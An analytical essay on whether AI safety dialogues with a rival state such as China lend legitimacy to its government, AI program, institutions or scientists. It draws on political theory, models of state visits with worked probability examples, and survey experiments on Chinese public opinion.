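# What AI safety engagement could legitimize in a rival state: its government, its AI program, its institutions or its scientists

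## What legitimacy means and who might give it to whom

AI safety engagement is deliberate contact between people or institutions in different states about how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It ranges from workshops of a dozen scientists to formal talks between governments. Since 2023, the most disputed contacts have been between Western countries and China, which has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Supporters argue that the effects of a serious accident would cross borders, so the states that build the most capable systems need to talk. One objection from critics is that talking "legitimizes" the other side.

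The critics have different targets. In 2023, when Britain was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Air Street Press, which belongs to a technology investor, opposed China's attendance, arguing that Beijing would use any opening to "legitimise and export its model of domestic repression". Liz Truss, a former prime minister, also objected to the invitation, in a letter that appears in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She wrote that "the regime in Beijing" was likely to break whatever it agreed to. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) focuses on two state-backed institutes with links to surveillance and the roughly 3,000 papers they have written with overseas researchers since 2020.

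To say that engagement "legitimized" a rival state can mean several things. Suppose a university in Oslo invites twelve researchers to a workshop on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and three of them work at a laboratory that a rival state funds. The group publishes a short summary, and a newspaper in the rival's capital prints a photograph of the meeting. Someone then complains that the workshop legitimized the other side. This could mean that the newspaper's readers now think better of their government because foreigners seem to respect it. It could mean that a foreign regulator who reads the summary concludes that the country's AI program is in responsible hands. It could also mean that foreign institutes now contact the laboratory ahead of a better group at a provincial university, or that ministry officials now listen to one of the three visitors, who was previously obscure.

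None of these outcomes requires the others, and they can conflict. If the newly prominent scientist tells the ministry that the national program is moving too fast, the scientist's new standing makes things harder for the program. Accepting the scientist as a colleague also does not commit anyone to accepting the government's goals for AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar distinction, supporting dialogue on catastrophic risk while warning that the Communist Party's goals for AI constrain individual Chinese scientists and companies.

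### Belief and moral right

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. In the descriptive sense, it is a fact about what people believe. In the sociologist Max Weber's classic account, every system of authority rests on a belief that gives prestige to those who exercise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber traced this belief to long tradition, faith in the rulers and trust in the legality of the rules. He thought it mattered because it produces a more stable order than self-interest or habit does.

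Kecheng Fang's *Praise from the International Community* (2021), a study of how Chinese media use foreign experts, quotes two later definitions that build on the same idea. The political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset defined legitimacy as a political system's capacity to "engender and maintain the belief" that its existing institutions are the most appropriate ones for the society. Bruce Gilley, a political scientist who specializes in China, defined it as the degree to which an authority holds and exercises power "with legality, justification and consent from the standpoint of all of its citizens".

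These differences in wording matter for engagement. Under Lipset's definition, a government works to produce the belief, and it could use a photograph of a foreign delegation to do so. Gilley's definition makes legitimacy a matter of degree, which allows for small gains, but it counts only the views of citizens. A visiting foreign minister or scientist therefore cannot give a government legitimacy directly, and can at most change what its citizens think.

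Other scholars consider a wider set of audiences. *Whose legitimacy beliefs count?* (Bexell, Jönsson and Stappert, 2021) treats legitimacy as beliefs that any group of actors may hold. It adopts a distinction between constituencies, who have institutional ties to an authority, and observers, who have none. The paper is about global bodies such as the World Health Organization, but the distinction also applies to states, where citizens are the government's constituency and foreign governments and publics are observers. The paper also adds the intermediary audience, which an institution addresses in the hope that it will persuade others. This category fits AI workshops rather well. A ministry that courts a visiting professor may mainly want to influence the newspaper readers who later see the professor's opinion in print.

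The political theorist David Beetham objected to defining legitimacy purely as belief. He argued that a power relationship is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their own beliefs, which is a stronger condition than their calling it legitimate. The objection matters here because citizens judge their government by standards they already hold. If those standards concern jobs, order and national independence, citizens may hear a foreigner praise their government's AI testing and still not consider the government any more legitimate.

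The second sense is moral legitimacy, i.e., whether an authority deserves acceptance, whatever people believe. John Locke required the consent of the governed, while John Rawls asked whether the state can justify its coercive power. Joseph Raz considered an authority legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. A foreign visitor cannot supply the consent or the justification. On Raz's account, a workshop that helped regulators prevent an accident would add slightly to their legitimacy by making their directives more worth following, but critics of engagement presumably do not have this in mind.

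People who object that engagement legitimizes a rival state seem to mean both that contact increases belief in an authority and that the authority does not deserve that belief. The second claim gives the objection its moral force, but it is not evidence for the first, which is an empirical claim about an audience. The word "legitimacy" is best kept for belief, and "moral legitimacy" for whether the authority deserves it.

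### Recognition, status and credibility

Legitimacy, the belief that a body is proper, also differs from three things that often accompany it. The first is recognition, which means treating another party as having a certain standing, either formally, as when one state opens an embassy in another, or simply in practice. The engaging side grants recognition, whereas legitimacy depends on what an audience thinks. A landlord who signs an agreement with squatters about when they will leave has recognized them as a party to a bargain, but the neighbors don't conclude that the squatters have a right to the flat. A body can also have legitimacy without recognition, as when every tenant in a building accepts an elected committee as their proper voice but the landlord refuses to deal with it.

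A state's status is its rank in the eyes of other states, so one state's rise can be another's fall. Legitimacy is different, because two neighbouring governments can both become more acceptable to their citizens without harming each other. A person can also have either one without the other. The strongest boy in a school yard has high status, but few of his classmates think he ought to give orders. Players in a village football league obey their volunteer referee, who has almost no status.

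Research on organizations has had to make the same separation. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, define an organization's legitimacy as its "perceived appropriateness" to a social system. They recommend dropping the word "desirable" from an older, much-cited definition because it invites confusion with status and reputation. They also classify organizations as "accepted", "proper", "debated" or "illegitimate". An organization is "accepted" if nobody is questioning its legitimacy, and "proper" if somebody has evaluated it and was satisfied, as when a food company passes an inspection. Many state-linked laboratories are "debated" abroad. A foreign partner that examines such a laboratory and then works with it might move it to "proper". Years of routine joint work might move it to "accepted", which is arguably the outcome that should worry critics most,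 because nobody would be examining the laboratory any more.

Credibility is the belief that a party is telling the truth or will do what it promises. Borrowers may believe a loan shark's threats without considering the business legitimate, and a town can accept its elected mayor as the rightful holder of the office while doubting the mayor's promises. Truss's complaint was largely about credibility, as was that of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic US senator who told Semafor that he did not see a path to an AI channel with China and doubted that Beijing was trustworthy. A Republican colleague, James Lankford, favoured talks because the United States and China are the two leading innovators. That reason concerns China's weight in the field and implies no view on whether its government is legitimate.

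Several other objections to engagement are about something else again, even where the same people raise them:

- Price. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note that US policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions to China merely to get a dialogue.
- Tactics. Critics whose view appears in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as a "performative cover" for raising its objections to export controls.
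- Constraint. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks and opposes signed agreements, for fear that one side would keep them and the other would not.
- Know-how. The Human Rights Foundation's case against joint research rests mainly on the knowledge that flows to the laboratories, which would flow just the same if nobody ever heard of the papers.

Each of these may be a good reason to refuse a meeting, but evidence for one of them is not evidence that the meeting would make anyone more acceptable to others.

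### Tracks and forms of contact

Diplomats sort contacts by who takes part. Track I means official talks, in which delegates speak for their governments. Track II covers unofficial contacts between private citizens or groups. Track 1.5 meetings are also unofficial, but some government officials attend in a private capacity. Brookings' *From Geneva* draws on R. David Edelman's seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security.

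The labels describe the formal position, which may differ from how outsiders see it. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) notes that Track II participants can have links to their governments so long as everyone understands them to be speaking for themselves. Guest, Aird and Heide expect Chinese participants to have closer links, on average, than American ones. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental body that receives state money and builds frontier models. They think it arguably has no US equivalent. One side may therefore regard a meeting as a conversation among professors while an audience on the other side sees something close to an official delegation.

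Contact within these tracks takes several forms, some more visible to outsiders than others. A workshop can be nearly invisible. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to keep confidential who said what and to consider withholding attendees' names, though they concede that secrecy can make a dialogue look less credible. If outsiders never learn of a workshop, it can legitimize its participants only in the eyes of one another and of the officials they report to.

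A joint statement publicly sets its signatories' names side by side. Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others have signed such statements at the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The newsletter AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported that Chinese and foreign scientists also signed the 2025 "Shanghai Consensus" on the sidelines of the World AI Conference. An invitation to a summit gives more recognition, because the host chooses the guests and everyone can see who they are. Britain had at first suggested inviting only "like-minded" governments to Bletchley, which made the later invitation to China more conspicuous.

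Partnerships between institutes last longer and name a particular body. The University of Bath, for instance, listed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese state-backed laboratory, as an international partner in a program that worked on recognizing people by their gait. This was ordinary research collaboration, not AI safety work, but a safety partnership would also put an institute's name on a foreign website. Finally, states deal with each other directly in intergovernmental dialogues. China and the United Kingdom have held one on AI, according to AI Safety in China, and *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reported that the White House announced another with China in September 2026.

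### Objects, audiences and the comparison with no contact

With four things that contact might legitimize and two broad audiences, there are eight possible gains. Each would leave different traces.

| What gains acceptance | Audience at home | Audience abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The government | More citizens or officials regard the rulers as the proper authority, and surveys show a larger rise among people who heard about the talks than among those who did not. | Foreign governments and voters find the rulers more acceptable to deal with, and legislators drop objections to visits or agreements that they used to oppose. |
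| The AI program | Officials and the public come to think the program responsibly run, and calls for audits or limits lose support. | Foreign regulators and buyers come to see the program as responsibly run, and they loosen restrictions on its models. |
| A state-linked institution | Ministries and competing institutes accept it as the proper body for AI safety, and it obtains staff, money or a formal mandate. | Foreign institutes and governments accept it as the body to deal with, and it appears on guest lists in place of its domestic competitors. |
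| An individual scientist | Colleagues and officials accept the scientist as a proper voice on AI risk, and requests to brief leaders or draft rules follow. | Foreign researchers and journalists accept the scientist as an independent expert, and they cite and invite the person without asking about political ties. |

The heading "Abroad" is crude because it covers both the engaging state's own legislators, who may disagree with one another as Blumenthal and Lankford do, and third countries with no part in the talks. People also don't always fit into one row. Yao is a Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua University. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association also elevates figures including him and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. An invitation to Yao could therefore count in the bottom row, the one above it, or both.

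The test for every cell is whether engagement leads the audience to accept the object more than it would with no contact, and whether that greater acceptance changes what the object can do.

The comparison is hard to make, and people on both sides of the argument skip it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) defends Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley partly on the ground that concern about catastrophic risk has since grown among Chinese policymakers, and that China's leaders now praise the summit. Both may be true even if the summit did not cause the concern, which Carnegie later traced to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. A critic who points to a government's higher standing after a round of talks has the same problem, because the country's economy and AI models also changed in the meantime and could have raised its standing.

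A state that its rivals refuse to engage can still seek legitimacy elsewhere. Air Street Press itself complains that Beijing set up the World Internet Conference, with Russia and other authoritarian states, to legitimize its model of state control over the internet. A government that can hold its own conference loses less from exclusion than one that can't, so the effect of a foreign invitation should be measured by how much legitimacy it adds to what that conference already provides.

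Seeking legitimacy also differs from gaining it. Fang identified 723 foreign experts whom 31 major Chinese news outlets had quoted in praise of China or its policies, which is good evidence that the Party-state values such praise. But the count does not measure what readers came to believe, and Fang suspects that the coverage may lose some of its effect over time because it is routine. Fang also removed scientists and engineers from the sample because the outlets mostly quoted them to explain technical matters, so the count provides little evidence about visiting AI researchers.

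The second half of the test concerns consequences. Deephouse and colleagues describe a legitimate organization as one with largely unquestioned freedom to pursue its activities, which suggests looking for changes in budgets, mandates and access, and for questions that people stop asking. A laboratory that is praised abroad but afterwards has the same funds, partners and export restrictions has gained something, though not much that a rival need fear. Contact can also leave a scientist less acceptable at home than staying away would have. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see US and Chinese participants who meet each other as improperly engaging with adversaries, and that this could damage the participants' careers.

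## Whether foreign contact strengthens a government at home

Foreign contact affects a government's would-be challengers and its ordinary citizens differently. A general considering a coup may use it to judge whether the coup would succeed, while a shop owner who reads about a foreign delegation may simply feel that the country is doing well. Political scientists have studied both reactions, but to state visits, development banks and newspaper quotations rather than AI safety talks. Their results apply to a dialogue between scientists only as far as it resembles those contacts.

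### What a visit tells would-be challengers

Recent US presidents have spent about a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign leaders, even though specialists could settle much of the business by telephone. In *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith (2020) explain this by what the other leader's opponents learn from a public meeting. They use "visit" for any face-to-face meeting between leaders that has some public element, including one in Washington, and "incumbent" for the leader who receives the attention.

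An incumbent wants opponents to believe that the army is loyal and the treasury is full, but they have little reason to trust an incumbent who says so. A foreign president's decision to court the incumbent is better evidence, because the president has sources of information that the opponents lack and would waste time and effort by courting a leader who soon fell.

Malis and Smith model this as a game between a foreign leader and a "citizen", who stands for anyone who could help to remove the incumbent, such as a faction in the ruling party, a protest movement or a bloc of voters. A challenge succeeds if the incumbent's strength is below a certain threshold and fails otherwise. Neither player observes that strength directly, but each has some information about it, part of which is private. The foreign leader decides whether to visit. The citizen sees whether a visit took place and then decides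 whether to challenge the incumbent.

A successful challenge brings the citizen a benefit δ, a failed one brings punishment of severity κ, and staying at home brings nothing. If q is the probability that the incumbent is weak, a challenge is worth the risk only when qδ > (1 − q)κ, or q > κ/(δ + κ), a threshold that rises as punishment becomes harsher.

The foreign leader hopes for a concession from the incumbent, worth η, such as a trade deal or a vote at the United Nations, which the incumbent can deliver only by staying in office. The visit takes up time worth ω whatever happens, and the visitor may also lose reputation, worth λ, if the incumbent falls soon after. The visitor may also prefer the incumbent to any successor, but that preference affects the decision only if the visit changes the odds of survival. If it doesn't, and p is the probability that the incumbent survives, a visit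 is worthwhile only when pη is greater than ω + (1 − p)λ. With invented values of 10 for the concession, 3 for the time and 4 for the reputation, the foreign leader should visit only if the chance of survival is above one half.

The citizen knows that the foreign leader reasons in this way, and can infer from a visit that the foreign leader's private information was favorable. A challenge then looks less promising, and some citizens who would have mounted one decide against it. Malis and Smith point out that the foreign leader need not be better informed than the citizen, as long as the information comes from separate sources, such as intelligence on the incumbent's health, a look at the state's finances or knowledge of coming aid. The argument also works without the loss of reputation, provided the visit takes some time and the concession is worth more than that time.

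In their example of Nicaragua, the US stopped public displays of support but continued material help. US presidents exchanged visits with Anastasio Somoza in 1967, 1968, 1970 and 1971, and the secretary of state went to Managua in 1973. The visits then stopped as the Sandinista rebellion grew, but American aid and covert help continued at a high level until Somoza fell in 1979. Barack Obama also avoided public displays of support in Egypt in 2011. After large protests began, he sent a former ambassador, long out of government service, to talk to Hosni Mubarak, and no serving State Department official met Mubarak.

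A visit can protect an incumbent in this way without making the incumbent more legitimate. A colonel who considers the president a usurper may see the photograph from Washington and cancel a coup because it would probably fail, while still believing that the president has no right to rule. Critics of engagement could still object that contact entrenches the government, but they would need evidence about removals from office rather than public esteem.

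### A worked example

How much opponents learn from the contact depends on how much more likely it is with a secure incumbent than with an insecure one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that opponents put the probability that their leader is secure at 0.60, and think a great power's president would visit a secure leader with probability 0.5 and an insecure one with probability 0.1. Of 100 such leaders, 60 would be secure, and 30 of those would receive a visit. Of the 40 insecure leaders, 4 would receive one. So 30 of the 34 visited leaders would be secure, and an opponent who sees a visit should raise the probability that the leader is secure from 0.60 to 0.88.

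Now suppose the contact is an unofficial workshop on AI safety, which takes place with probability 0.5 if the leader is secure and 0.45 if not. Thirty secure leaders and 18 insecure ones would have a workshop in their country. Since 30 out of 48 is 62.5%, the opponent's belief that the leader is secure should hardly change.

| Contact | Belief that the leader is secure, before | Chance of contact if secure | Chance of contact if insecure | Belief after |
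|---|---|---|---|---|
| State visit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Unofficial workshop | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| State visit | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.996 |
| Unofficial workshop | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.982 |

The difference can determine whether an opponent challenges the leader. If the opponent would gain twice as much from a successful challenge as it would lose from a failed one, it should act whenever the probability that the leader is weak exceeds one third. Before any contact that probability is 0.40, so the opponent would act. The state visit lowers it to 0.12, which is enough to deter the opponent, but the workshop lowers it only to 0.375, so the opponent would still act.

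The two workshop probabilities are close because a workshop lacks most of the features that make a state visit informative. A foundation or an institute pays for it, and no head of government gives up any time. The participants want to learn how to test AI models, and they can use what they learn even if the government changes a month later. No one expects a professor of machine learning to have private knowledge about whether the host's generals are loyal. The probabilities in the example are not exactly equal because a cautious organizer might avoid a country on the brink of civil war.

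The same arithmetic applies when there is no contact. In the example, 66 of the 100 leaders receive no state visit, and 30 of those 66 are secure, so an opponent who sees no visit should lower the probability that the leader is secure to 0.45. Staying away therefore makes a leader look less secure if opponents thought a visit was possible. The absence of a workshop lowers the probability only to 0.58, and only if an opponent notices it.

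When opponents are already 98% sure that their leader is secure, even a state visit raises their belief by less than two percentage points. If foreign contact does strengthen a firmly established one-party state, it is therefore more likely to do so in some way other than by changing the plans of people who want to overthrow it.

### The record of American and Russian visits

Malis and Smith tested their model on US presidents' visits between 1960 and 2013. Their main data set has 6,023 entries, one for each leader in each year, covering 1,156 leaders and 955 removals from office. They compared leaders who met the president in a given year with those who did not, adjusting for factors outsiders could see, including economic growth, the leader's age, protests, purges, trade and aid. Leaders who met the president had a 51 to 70% lower risk of removal, depending on the kind of visit and the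 statistical model.

These are relative reductions. If a leader's risk of losing office within the year is 10%, a 60% reduction lowers it to 4%. If the risk is 1%, the same reduction lowers it to 0.4%, a change few people in the country would notice.

The reduction was larger for coups, revolts and other irregular removals than for removals under the normal rules. Malis and Smith's coefficients correspond to reductions of about 80% for irregular removals and 58 to 69% for regular ones. The data include only 182 irregular removals, so the 80% figure is less certain.

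Opponents learn little from a visit that everyone expected. Malis and Smith therefore predicted that visits would matter most for unlikely partners. They found a larger effect for leaders who faced strikes, protests, riots or purges, and also for leaders whose human rights records the US government criticized most severely. All four estimates for unrest were in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant. These findings should interest critics of engagement more than the rest of the study, because a rival's leader is almost by definition an unlikely partner. A meeting with the US president could matter a great deal if that leader's hold on power is also in doubt.

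The main problem with the estimates is that presidents choose whom to meet. In Malis and Smith's data, presidents were less likely to meet leaders who were old, faced an election or had unrest at home. Adjusting for these visible signs doesn't fully solve the problem, because in the model presidents also act on private information about which leaders will last. A meeting may help a leader survive by making opponents hold back, but presidents also tend to pick leaders who are already secure. Survival rates alone cannot separate these two causes.

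Malis and Smith reply that if presidents were merely picking survivors, visits should predict survival least well where it is hardest to foresee, as with unrest and coups. They found the reverse. They also got consistent results when they used the shift in priorities between presidents' first and second terms to isolate visits that had little to do with the foreign leader's prospects. These answers are reasonable but not conclusive, because a president with good intelligence might be especially good at telling which shaky-looking leaders will survive. Obama received King Abdullah of Jordan in May 2011, during months of protests, and the king kept his throne. The visit may have discouraged the king's opponents, or Obama may have known they would fail. The estimate of 51 to 70% probably reflects both the effect of visits and presidents' foresight, and so overstates what the visits themselves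 achieved.

Malis and Smith's earlier model, in *A global game of diplomacy* (2019), includes four reasons why visited leaders might last longer. Visitors choose safer leaders, citizens learn from that choice, and the visitor may bring material support. The fourth reason is that each discouraged citizen gives others a reason to stay at home, which amplifies the effects of learning and material support. A scientists' dialogue brings no arms or budget support, and its organizers do not choose countries by how secure their rulers are. Only learning remains, and in the worked example citizens learned very little, so there was little effect to amplify.

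Leaders behave as if visits were worth having. In 1978 the British government advised the Queen that a state visit was a "mandatory" part of an arms deal with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Malis and Smith found that after leaders met the US president, their countries voted more like the United States at the United Nations and imported more American goods. *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024), their later work, models how leaders bargain for such displays of support by making concessions. This slightly complicates the case against high-level contact. If a rival's leader badly wants a meeting, the visitor could in principle ask for a commitment on AI safety in return. A workshop of scientists doesn't provide this leverage, because the leader gains so little from it.

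Russia's visits seem to follow a different pattern. In *Giving a hand to autocrats*, Balci and Aras (2025) collected original data for 1991 to 2023 to test whether Moscow uses high-level visits to support authoritarian governments under pressure. They found that domestic instability generally makes a country less likely to receive official visits, but makes an authoritarian country more likely to receive one from Russia. They connect this to Russia's competition with the United States, particularly after democratic revolutions removed several of Moscow's protégés in the early 2000s.

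If Russian officials visit a client government because it is in trouble, its opponents should not take the visit as a sign that Russia thinks the government is secure. The visit may even confirm that the trouble is serious. It deters a challenge only if opponents take it as a promise of help, in which case they are responding to Russian power rather than to a Russian forecast of the government's survival. Balci and Aras's finding is about where the officials go, and it does not establish that their visits helped governments last longer.

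Neither account fits AI safety contact between rivals very well. An American or British delegation discussing model testing in Beijing is not offering protection, and nobody would expect its government to send troops if China's were in danger. Official AI talks fit Malis and Smith's model better than workshops do, because a government has decided to hold them. But talks between middle-ranking officials require almost nothing of a president, and a procedure for reporting AI accidents would be useful under any successor. When two heads of government announce AI talks at a summit, opponents may well learn something from the summit, but they would have learned much the same if the leaders had discussed trade instead.

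### Foreign praise in the Chinese press

Most citizens learn about foreign contact from the news. Corda and Casiraghi (2026) argue in *Even sovereignist rulers need foreign friends* that a leader's meetings abroad affect legitimacy at home mainly through news coverage. When state media report a meeting, the leader appears to have the respect of foreign peers, and citizens may conclude that they should respect the leader too. On this account, the symbolism can strengthen the leader's legitimacy even if the meeting brings no money or treaty. Leaders who expect bad coverage can send a junior official or keep the meeting secret.

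Corda and Casiraghi applied the argument to all the international visits of African leaders from 1990 to 2022. They focused on "sovereignist" leaders, who stress national autonomy in their speeches and might therefore want to avoid foreigners. As such rhetoric grew stronger, leaders did not cut back on foreign contact. They moved away from former colonial powers, particularly where they had other partners, but kept up relations with other advanced economies. Leaders apparently care which foreigners they are seen with. The study treats visits as a sign that leaders are seeking legitimacy, so it cannot show whether the visits impressed people at home.

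China's press is a more detailed example of how a state uses foreign approval. In Fang's study of 31 Chinese outlets, 723 foreign experts account for 2,076 quotations in articles published in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. Americans made up 41.2% of the experts and Britons 11.2%, so more than half came from two countries whose political systems the same outlets often criticized. Economists were the largest professional group, at 41.4%. The outlets quoted the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz most often, 97 times in all, and every outlet quoted him at least once. Party outlets averaged 67.2 quotations each, compared with 44.7 for commercial ones.

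The American share suggests that an editor who wanted to praise China's AI policy would find a well-known US AI scientist useful to cite. However, a visiting researcher who only explained how to test a model for dangerous abilities would probably have been among the scientists and engineers whom Fang left out of the sample. A researcher who told a reporter that Beijing takes AI risk more seriously than Washington would have been more like the economists in the sample.

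Fang did not survey readers but cites the political scientist Susan Shirk's observation that Chinese academics considered the nationalist tabloid *Global Times* "informative and credible" after it began to feature foreign experts. This suggests that foreign names can help, but it concerns the tabloid's reputation, not the government's.

Party editors can obtain foreign praise without a meeting. Fang notes that Party outlets can take excerpts from Western media and reframe them, so a foreigner who refuses all interviews may still appear. In 2019 the *People's Daily* ran an admiring article under the name of Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand, who denied having written it. The newspaper's staff had built it from an interview the previous December. The case shows that contact can supply material, and an editor could just as easily present one scientist's remark as approval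 of the whole government. But an AI researcher who has published a paper, given a podcast interview and posted on social media has already supplied plenty of material, and a workshop mainly adds a new photograph and a local setting.

### What happens when citizens hear the news

Survey experiments come closer to measuring effects, because researchers decide at random who receives which information. *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* (Tan, Steinberg and McDowell, 2021) reports three such experiments in China, on the Belt and Road Initiative (Chinese infrastructure projects abroad), the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the donation of COVID-19 vaccines. Each had between 2,700 and 3,200 participants. One group read accurate information about the program's successes, another read accurate information about its failures, and a third read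 neither. The participants then rated their satisfaction with the central government from 0 to 10.

| Program and date | Average satisfaction without extra information | Change after news of success | Change after news of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road, April 2019 | 8.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Infrastructure bank, July 2019 | 7.69 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Vaccine donations, April 2021 | 8.50 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

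News of success had no statistically significant effect on satisfaction with the government in any of the three experiments. The changes were small, and two were negative. News of failure lowered satisfaction by about 0.2 points each time, though the result for the infrastructure bank was only weakly significant. Tan and colleagues suggest that good news had no effect because satisfaction was already high and participants had already heard similar news in the official media. Some may also have taken it for propaganda.

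After reading about failure, people agreed less strongly that they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, and this loss of national pride accounted for 40 to 50% of the drop in satisfaction. Worse expectations for the economy did not reliably explain the drop. In the published version, *Global economic influence and domestic regime support* (2025), Tan and colleagues again attribute it to weaker pride rather than to economic prospects.

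These results suggest that a successful AI safety dialogue would probably not make Chinese citizens more satisfied with their government. But the bad news in the study included some prominent countries staying out of Belt and Road and several influential countries refusing to join the bank. If citizens heard that foreigners had similarly refused to talk to China about AI, they might think slightly less of their government. Contact would then help the government by preventing that drop in opinion, which would strengthen the case against engagement. In that case, the right comparison would be between the good-news and bad-news groups, which differed by 0.26 points on a 0-to-10 scale for Belt and Road, 0.08 for the bank and 0.04 for vaccines.

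Even these gaps may exaggerate the effect of a boycott of scientific talks. The failure messages mixed foreign refusals with other disappointments, such as canceled projects and slow lending, so the refusals' contribution is unknown. The state also has no reason to describe a snub to citizens neutrally. It could ignore it or present it as foreign hostility, and the experiments tested neither response. The samples came from a paid online service whose users are younger and better educated than the population, although Tan and colleagues found that the effects varied little by age, education or income.

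The political scientist Haifeng Huang has more direct evidence, published in *International Organization*, on whether Chinese citizens care what foreigners think. In 2021 Huang asked 2,545 people to guess the results of six real opinion polls about China. One result was the typical share of people in 14 advanced economies who viewed China favorably, which was 24%. Participants overestimated China's popularity by an average of 34.4 percentage points per question, and 65.4% guessed too high on all six.

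Huang then told a randomly chosen half of the participants the real results. Their evaluations of China's situation and political system, including their trust in the government, fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and their expectations for China's success abroad fell by 6.4 points. When Huang questioned participants again two to four weeks later, the differences were still 4.9 and 5.9 points. Views on most policy questions did not change. For example, people who had learned that foreigners disliked China did not become more favorable to democracy.

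In 2025, Huang surveyed 559 Chinese students at Ohio State University. They also overestimated China's popularity, though by less. Correcting them made them less nationalistic and less likely to think China was on the right track.

Huang's results support the critics on one point. Beliefs about foreign opinion do affect what Chinese citizens think of their government, and the effect is larger than the roughly 2 points that Tan and colleagues found on the same 100-point scale. If foreign contact raised those beliefs, it could add to the government's legitimacy. But most citizens already greatly overestimate the world's opinion of China, so another story about respectful foreigners would match what they already assume. Huang demonstrated an effect only for unwelcome information and did not test whether such a story would further raise citizens' opinion of the government.

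Contact might even slightly hurt the government's image. In Huang's studies, people who had visited foreign developed countries or relied on foreign media overestimated China's popularity less than others did. This is only a correlation, and people who travel may differ in other ways. Still, a Chinese researcher who spends a week with foreign colleagues might come home with a less inflated view of the country's reputation.

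*Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid* (Shen and Shuyan Huang, 2026), a working paper from the research laboratory AidData, comes closest to testing the effect of the photograph and the admiring quotation. Its experiment involved 2,954 Chinese internet users in early 2026. Some read a message, adapted from the *People's Daily*, about foreign praise for Chinese aid. Others read that aid helps the economy, shows global leadership, strengthens China in geopolitical competition or meets a humanitarian duty. The comparison groups received either no message or a bare statistic about aid.

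Foreign praise increased support, as did the economic and geopolitical messages. The strongest messages raised it by about 0.1 standard deviations, or a tenth of the typical spread in people's answers. The global leadership message was somewhat weaker, and the humanitarian one was weaker still. Naming the *People's Daily* as the source made no clear difference, so readers did not seem to discount praise that came from the Party's newspaper.

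The messages led participants to support foreign aid, but Shen and Huang did not test whether they also improved anyone's opinion of the government. A comparable message about foreign scientists praising China's safety work might make citizens more willing to pay for that work, or for AI diplomacy, without changing their opinion of the leadership. People often approve of a policy without thinking better of the rulers, especially when they already approved of them.

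Shen and Huang also found that the messages worked best on people who said they never saw news about foreign aid, with an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. This could matter for AI safety, a newer subject than aid and one on which many citizens have presumably heard little from official media. The estimate is fragile because only one or two percent of the participants, some 30 to 60 people, were in this group. But the pattern across the other groups was consistent with it, and it makes sense that a message has more effect on people who have not heard it many times.

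In all these experiments, every participant in the relevant group read the message, but not every citizen would hear about a scientists' dialogue. Suppose that news of a dialogue raised satisfaction with the government by 0.2 points out of 10 among those who heard it. This assumption is generous to the critics, because in Tan and colleagues' experiments bad news had an effect that large and good news had none. If one citizen in a hundred heard about the dialogue, average satisfaction would rise by 0.002 points. No survey of ordinary size could detect so small a change, and it would probably be of little use to a government.

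State television could give the dialogue a much larger audience, and the organizers can't control what it shows, even if they decline to pose for the cameras. But even if half the country saw the report, the average gain would be only 0.1 points under the same generous assumption. Promoting the talks heavily would also be risky for the government. The experiments suggest that if the foreign scientists later walked out publicly and people at home heard about it, the government could lose more than it had gained from the opening ceremony.

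## Whether safety talks make a national AI program look responsible

A foreign regulator may have a fixed opinion of the Chinese government but hardly any opinion of how Chinese companies test their models. Safety talks are therefore more likely to improve the reputation of China's AI program than that of its government. The program here means the leading developers, the state bodies that fund and supervise them, and the rules they follow. People who call such a program "responsible" may mean that its developers handle risk competently, that its purposes are acceptable, or that other countries should stop restricting it. Any of these can be true without the others, so evidence that developers handle risk competently is not enough reason to lift restrictions.

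### What evidence each claim needs

An outsider judging a program's competence needs test results for named models, produced by methods others can repeat. It also helps to know what happened after a bad result, such as whether the company delayed the release and whether a regulator could have forced it to. A meeting can supply some of this if the right people come. An engineer who has spent a year testing whether models help with biological weapons can answer questions that a diplomat can't. But a careless developer can also send a good engineer, and a delegate can describe a test without revealing whether anyone acted on it.

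Whether a program's purposes are acceptable depends on who uses its systems and for what. The evidence is in police and military contracts, the laws on what models may say, and how agencies use the systems. Safety researchers rarely know much about the contracts and have no authority over them. Someone who objects to Chinese AI because of surveillance would learn almost nothing relevant from even an excellent session on testing models for deception.

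The case for lifting a restriction depends on the reason for it. If a country bans a chatbot because it leaks personal data, proof that the developer has fixed the leak is a good reason to lift the ban. US limits on chip sales, however, are largely meant to slow China's progress in AI with military uses. Evidence that Chinese developers are careful does not address that concern and could strengthen it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that more robust and controllable AI would be more likely to end up in military systems and could make China "a more formidable competitor". A better reputation for competence could therefore lead to tighter restrictions on a program.

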